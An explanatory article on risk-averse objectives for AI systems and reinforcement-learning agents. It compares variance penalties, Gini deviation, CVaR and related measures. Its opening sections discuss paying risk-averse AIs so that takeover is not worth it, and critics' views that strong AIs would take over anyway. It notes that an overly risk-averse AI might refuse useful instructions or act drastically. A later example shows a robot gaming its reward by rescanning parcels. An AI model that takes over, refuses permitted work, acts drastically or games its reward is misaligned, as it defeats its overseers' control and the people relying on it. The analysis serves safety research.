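Exponential utility has no lower limit, so large losses dominate decisions. With α = 0.01, a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000 outweighs a near-certain gain of any size, although the expected loss is only 0.002 cents. Forethought warns that an AI this risk-averse about human welfare might refuse useful instructions or do something drastic to prevent a tiny risk. It therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

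The formula for the payment also shows that the protection ends once an AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Forethought accepts this and hopes to use less powerful AIs to help make later ones safe. In the forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argues that a strong AI would take over to remove the risk that people pose to its goals. Forethought calculates that, in its example, such uncertainty raises the necessary payment by less than one unit. But the calculation assumes that the AI is more likely to be paid than to take over successfully, so the objection still applies to the strongest systems.

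Another critic thinks failed takeover attempts could usefully convince people of the danger, and that cautious AIs might instead wait until they can succeed. The authors reply that people could get evidence by paying AIs to reveal their goals. For example, anyone with access could give the AI $100, tell it to donate the money to a charity and see whether it obeys. The critic still expects a failed takeover to be more convincing, but on balance would prefer risk-averse AIs.

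Payment also works poorly when nobody can tell good work from bad, as often happens in safety research. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can judge the results. In its example, a five-year delay raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $633.

### Can training produce this attitude?

The proposal depends on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to a real chance of taking over, which nobody can safely test. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes than that in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote a first-person description of an agent with α = 0.01 and trained four language models to behave as though they had been given it. An earlier study trained models directly on examples of the correct choices, and their risk aversion carried over only partly from low to astronomically high stakes.

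When the researchers changed the form of the questions, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words, the best versions of two models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on examples. For the other two models, training on examples worked as well or better. One model became too cautious, and all four came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. The test questions also described imaginary money, so the results don't show how the models would handle money of their own.

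Without such training, language models seem to be moving toward risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 tokens on average. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so greater capability doesn't always bring risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

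## When does limiting variance produce worse behaviour?

In the Forethought example, an agent that maximised the mean minus a multiple of the variance turned down a free, even chance of $1,000. The same can happen at small stakes, such as when an agent with a penalty weight of k = 1 chooses between a sure 0 and an even chance of 0 or 4. The sure 0 scores 0. The gamble has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. The agent takes the sure 0, although the gamble can never leave it worse off.

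### Good surprises count as risk

This choice violates dominance, the principle that an agent should not reject an option that does at least as well in every outcome and better in some. For an even chance of 0 or G, the penalised score is G/2 − kG²/4, which rises until G reaches 1/k, then falls, and is negative when G exceeds 2/k. With k = 1, an agent that could throw away part of a prize of 4 would therefore keep only 1. The same fault makes an agent decline free reward in the two-stage task. A cap of V ≤ 1 also excludes the gamble and allows the sure 0.

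Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have:

- Monotonicity: if one option does at least as well as another in every outcome, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount lowers the risk by that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling all the stakes doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

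If we measure risk by kV − J, it has only the second property, translation invariance. Doubling the stakes quadruples the variance, which violates positive homogeneity, and so does holding two copies of the same bet, which violates subadditivity. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance restores these two properties but not monotonicity. For example, a 1% chance of winning 100 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10, so even a penalty of 0.2 times the standard deviation makes the agent prefer a certain reward of 0, although the bet can't lose.

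The fault does not arise when returns are Gaussian, because one Gaussian return can dominate another only if both have the same variance, and J − kV then favours the one with the higher mean. Totals made up of many small, independent rewards are often close to Gaussian. Penalising deviations both above and below the mean is also right when the designer wants to hit a target. A paper mill, for example, loses money on sheets that are too heavy as well as too light.

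### The shape of the tail

Bet A wins or loses 10 with equal probability. Bet B has a 1% chance of losing 99.5 and a 99% chance of gaining about 1. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, so no rule based only on mean and variance can distinguish them. But someone with reserves of 50 would survive A whether it wins or loses, and would have a 1% chance of ruin with B.

García and Fernández warn that, for this reason, a policy with a small variance can still carry a large risk. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 adds only 1 to the variance. A variance cap of 10 would allow that chance but exclude bet A.

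A variance limit still offers some protection. By Cantelli's inequality, a policy with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 loses 99.5 or more in at most about 1% of runs. Bet B is the worst case the inequality allows. A designer may accept that bound, but telling A from B requires measuring something other than the mean and variance.

### Learning can stall

A variance penalty can also keep an agent from learning a policy whose return has no variance. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *An Alternative to Variance* with a six-by-six grid maze. Each step gives a reward of −1, except on a red square, where the reward is −15, −1 or 13 and averages −1. The shortest route to the goal crosses the red square, and a slightly longer one avoids it. The longer route always earns the same total, so its return has zero variance whatever the reward for reaching the goal.

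The goal's reward differs from the others on that route, so the per-step reward has a variance of 10 if the goal is worth 10 and about 36 if it is worth 20. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson's method penalises this variance by replacing each reward r with r − kr² + 2kyr, where y is the current mean reward per step. At the start of training y is about −0.1, so with k = 0.2 a goal worth 20 becomes a penalty of about 61. Walking to it then scores about −70, and wandering until the 100-step limit scores −95 or worse, so the agent still heads for the goal. A goal worth 40 becomes a penalty of 281.5, and the best policy is to stay away from it.

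A better starting policy wouldn't help, because the problem is the objective. Even on the safe route, y is only about 0.03, so the goal would still be a penalty of about 280.

Penalties on the variance of the whole return don't have this particular fault, but they can stall at the start. Suppose the agent's total is −100 if it never reaches the goal and 30 if it takes the safe route. If it reaches the goal with probability p, then

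mean = −100 + 130p

variance = 130² × p(1 − p)

When the probability p of reaching the goal is small, each extra percentage point raises the mean by 1.3 and the variance by nearly 169. Any penalty weight k above 1/130 therefore pushes the agent towards reaching the goal less often, although always reaching it would give the highest mean and no variance. With k = 1, the agent improves only if it already reaches the goal in almost half its runs. Training without a penalty until the agent reaches the goal reliably, and then adding the penalty, would avoid this problem.

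In Luo and colleagues' experiments, three methods that penalise return variance performed worse when the reward for reaching the goal rose from 20 to 40. They attribute this to the squared returns in the gradient, which make learning sensitive to the size of the rewards. In a simulated moon landing, where a successful landing earned 100 and the right half of the ground added random rewards, the same three methods learned no reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues' method also failed to land, because its change to the rewards made the reward for landing negative.

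Dividing the mean by the standard deviation, as the Sharpe ratio does, can also make an agent extremely cautious. The ratio grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, so a tiny certain gain beats any risky one. García and Fernández report that an agent trained to maximise this ratio in an investment problem almost never bought the riskier asset.

### Measuring only the shortfall

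Semivariance is the average squared shortfall below a reference level, such as the mean, where returns above that level count as zero shortfall. The table compares it with two other substitutes for variance. Gini deviation is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs, and CVaR is the average loss in the worst fraction of runs, where the user chooses the fraction. Bet C is the mirror image of bet B, with a 1% chance of winning 99.5 and a 99% chance of losing about 1.

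| Bet | Variance | Semivariance | Gini deviation | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: even chance of ±10 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| B: rare large loss | 100 | 99 | 1 | 99.5 | 9 |
| C: rare large gain | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Semivariance ranks the three bets as most people would, but it can still violate dominance if the reference level is the mean. An even chance of 0 or 10 has a mean of 5 and a semivariance of 12.5, so with k = 1 it scores −7.5, and the agent again prefers a sure 0. The larger prize raises the mean, which makes the outcome of 0 a larger shortfall.

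Penalising shortfall below a fixed target solves this, because extra reward can never increase the shortfall. It also removes the squared mean, so the agent can plan backwards with an augmented state. But the designer has to choose the target, the penalty still depends on the scale of the rewards, and only runs below the target provide information about risk.

### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose Gini deviation, written D, as a replacement for variance. The two have similar formulas:

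D = ½ E|W₁ − W₂|

V = ½ E[(W₁ − W₂)²]

where W₁ and W₂ are the returns of two independent runs. Without the square, doubling every reward doubles D as well as J, so the designer can keep the same penalty weight.

Gini deviation also has a useful form in terms of ranks. If we order all possible runs from worst to best and let u be a run's position, from 0 to 1, then J − kD is an average in which each run has the weight

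1 − k(2u − 1)

With k = 1, the weight falls steadily from 2 for the worst run to 0 for the best. No weight is negative, so neither extra reward nor reaching the goal more often can lower the score, and the stall described above disappears. These guarantees require k ≤ 1. In the maze, Luo and colleagues used 1.2, which gives a negative weight to the best 8% of runs. At that setting, a 5% chance of winning 100 scores −0.7, lower than the score of 0 for winning nothing.

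Their algorithm runs the policy several times, sorts the returns and uses the gaps between them to estimate the gradient of D. In the moon-landing task, the algorithm earned about as much as an ordinary policy gradient method and landed more often on the side without random rewards. On three simulated robots, it earned more than the methods based on return variance and spent less time in a noisy area, which Zhang and colleagues' method also learned to avoid. In two further tasks, the noise shrank as the robot moved forward, and only the Gini method clearly tended to move forward.

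The algorithm needs between 10 and 50 complete runs for each batch of updates, whereas some of its competitors update after every run or every step. Gini deviation is also worse than variance at detecting rare disasters. In the table, B's Gini deviation is a fifth of A's, so an agent that penalises it would prefer the bet with the 1% chance of ruin. The standard deviation is always at least √3 times D, so a cap on variance also limits D, but a cap on D doesn't limit variance. (The paper prints this inequality with the variance in place of the standard deviation, where it can fail.)

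### CVaR and its discarded runs

CVaR has all four properties that Artzner and colleagues proposed. It also reflects the danger of bet B, but only if the chosen fraction is small enough. At 1%, B's CVaR is ten times as bad as A's. At 10%, B's is slightly better, because the average then includes nine small gains for every large loss.

The main drawback of optimizing CVaR is that the usual algorithm learns only from the worst fraction of runs. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) explains that the agent therefore learns nothing from successful runs, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues named "blindness to success" in 2022. The update also weights each bad run by the gap between its return and the cutoff for the worst fraction, so it vanishes if all the bad runs end equally badly. This happened in a maze, where the standard CVaR algorithm never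 learned a reasonable policy.

The remedy uses the fact that CVaR is an average of quantiles. The return's 5% quantile is the level it falls below in 5% of runs. Unlike CVaR, a quantile can be optimised step by step. At the start of a run, the algorithm picks a random quantile from the worst fraction and looks up its estimated value. It subtracts each reward as it arrives and finds the quantile of the next state's return that matches the remainder. If the value is 10 and the first reward is 4, it looks for the quantile with a value of 6. Every run can then contribute to learning. Luo and Delage add these updates to the usual CVaR updates, which doesn't change the overall objective because both represent the same quantity.

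With 20 runs per update, the combined method quickly settled on the safe route in the maze. It was the only method that learned to land almost always on the safe side in the moon landing, and it did well at balancing a pendulum while avoiding a noisy area. Luo and Delage don't know whether the quantile updates converge from every starting point, but phasing them out during training keeps the guarantees of the usual method. Their policies also ignore the reward collected so far, although the best policy for CVaR generally depends on it.

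### Optimized certainty equivalents as constraints

Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of measures that includes CVaR. For a random reward Z, the measure is

max over t of (t + E[g(Z − t)])

where g is a function that the designer chooses. One way to read the formula is that the agent takes an amount t for certain and uses g to value the uncertain remainder. If g(x) = x − kx², the result is the mean minus k times the variance. This g falls once x is above 1/(2k), which is why a variance penalty can punish extra reward. Any g that never falls avoids the problem, including those that produce CVaR and exponential utility.

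In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) use these measures as constraints. An ordinary learning algorithm trains the policy on a modified reward, while an outer loop adjusts t and a Lagrange multiplier. They tested the method with CVaR on four simulated navigation tasks, adding random noise to the robot's actions. The table compares the results with those of PPO, which had no safety constraint.

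| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constraint reduced all recorded costs to zero, but on Button the robot also lost almost 90% of its reward. Each figure is an average over the last ten test runs. With no violations in ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

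These constraints apply to the reward or cost of a single step, not to the cumulative total. Like per-step variance, they treat bad steps scattered over many runs the same as bad steps concentrated in one. In the navigation tasks, each step's cost is either 0 or 1. If a fraction q of steps break a rule, the CVaR for the worst fraction β is q/β, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting CVaR is equivalent to setting a stricter limit on the mean. CVaR adds more than a stricter mean limit when the cost can take many values, as in the tests with speed limits.

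Lee and colleagues prove that their method gives an exact solution to the original problem if some policy strictly satisfies the constraints for every t in a range around the best value. Otherwise the solution is approximate. The method also takes more computation than ordinary constrained learning, because each change to t or the multiplier requires finding a new, nearly optimal policy.

### Ten criteria on two mazes

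*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, October 2026) compares ten criteria for choosing actions. The agent learns only from recorded runs of varying quality, so an action may look good because of one lucky recording. The table shows how often a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in two mazes. The first maze had teleporters that moved the robot at random, and the recordings for the second came from exploration and had highly variable results.

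| Criterion | Teleport maze | Exploration maze |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38% | 84% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 46% | 85% |
| Exponential utility | 44% | 86% |
| CVaR | 54% | 2% |
| Sharpe ratio | 25% | 64% |
| Sortino ratio | 30% | 70% |
| CPW | 37% | 87% |
| Norm | 36% | 84% |
| Wang | 40% | 86% |
| Kang and Kwon's criterion | 71% | 93% |

CPW, Norm and Wang are other ways of reweighting the possible returns. The Sortino ratio divides the mean by a measure of downside risk. Both ratios did worse than the plain mean in both mazes. This may be because agents in such mazes usually get a penalty for every step, which makes the mean negative. A larger spread then brings the ratio closer to zero, which counts as an improvement.

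CVaR did better than the mean in one maze and almost always failed in the other. Kang and Kwon attribute the failures to excessive caution. If nearly every action in the recordings sometimes led to failure, the worst outcomes would also be little help in telling which action was better. The variance penalty did no harm in either maze, but its advantage over the mean was small compared with the differences between the five training runs.

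The winning criterion gives each possible return z the weight

p(z) × (1 − C(z))^δ

where p(z) is its probability, C(z) is the probability of a return of z or less, and δ sets the degree of caution. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Despite the paper's title, this doesn't penalise variance directly. At δ = 1, it matches the mean minus the Gini deviation, apart from a small error due to using a limited number of possible returns.

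This criterion also performs badly when it is too cautious. In the exploration maze, the robot succeeded in 82% of runs at δ = 0, 94% at δ = 2, 65% at δ = 4 and none at δ = 5 or above. The teleport maze needed more caution, and Kang and Kwon used δ = 7 there. They also warn that some variance is unavoidable in a very random environment, and penalising it can make a policy too cautious.

The experiment measures how often the robot succeeds but not how bad its failures are. It shows that risk-averse criteria can help an agent pick reliable actions from mixed recordings, a different purpose from preventing disasters.

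### When the reward is wrong

None of these substitutes helps if the reward is wrong. Suppose the courier robot earns 10 whenever its scanner registers a delivery, and it discovers that it can scan the same parcel repeatedly. Repeated scanning earns exactly 200 per shift, while real deliveries earn 150 on average, with a standard deviation of 30 (a variance of 900). Repeated scanning satisfies any lower bound on the mean that real deliveries satisfy, and it has no variance. A variance cap below 900 would therefore rule out real deliveries but allow repeated scanning.

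A milder version of this problem affects the robot tasks used to test risk aversion. Luo and Delage left out two popular tasks because policies could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made it hard to say what would count as risk-averse behaviour.

A variance cap can rule out the courier's trick if the designer treats the reward as uncertain. Suppose the designer assigns a 10% probability to repeated scans being worthless. Scanning then has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 60, twice that of real deliveries, so a variance cap between 900 and 3,600 excludes it. But this works only if the designer has considered that the scans might be worthless.

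### When the environment changes

A limit computed for one environment may fail in another. García and Fernández note that the environment can change while a policy is in use.

Suppose a machine takes 100 steps per run, and each step has an independent 1% chance of a fault that costs 10. The mean cost is 10 and the variance is 99, just within a cap of 100. If wear doubles the fault rate, the mean rises to 20 and the variance to 196.

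The variance can exceed its cap even when the mean stays the same, so monitoring the average cost would not reveal the change. If the fault rate is 0.5% on dry days and 1.5% on wet days, and the two kinds of day are equally common, the mean cost is still 10, but the variance is about 124.

A designer can prepare for such changes by requiring the policy to meet the cap under every plausible model. This protects only against the changes that the models include, and it further limits the reward the policy can earn. To keep the machine's variance below 100 even if the fault rate doubles, the designer would have to choose a policy whose variance is about 50 at the current fault rate.
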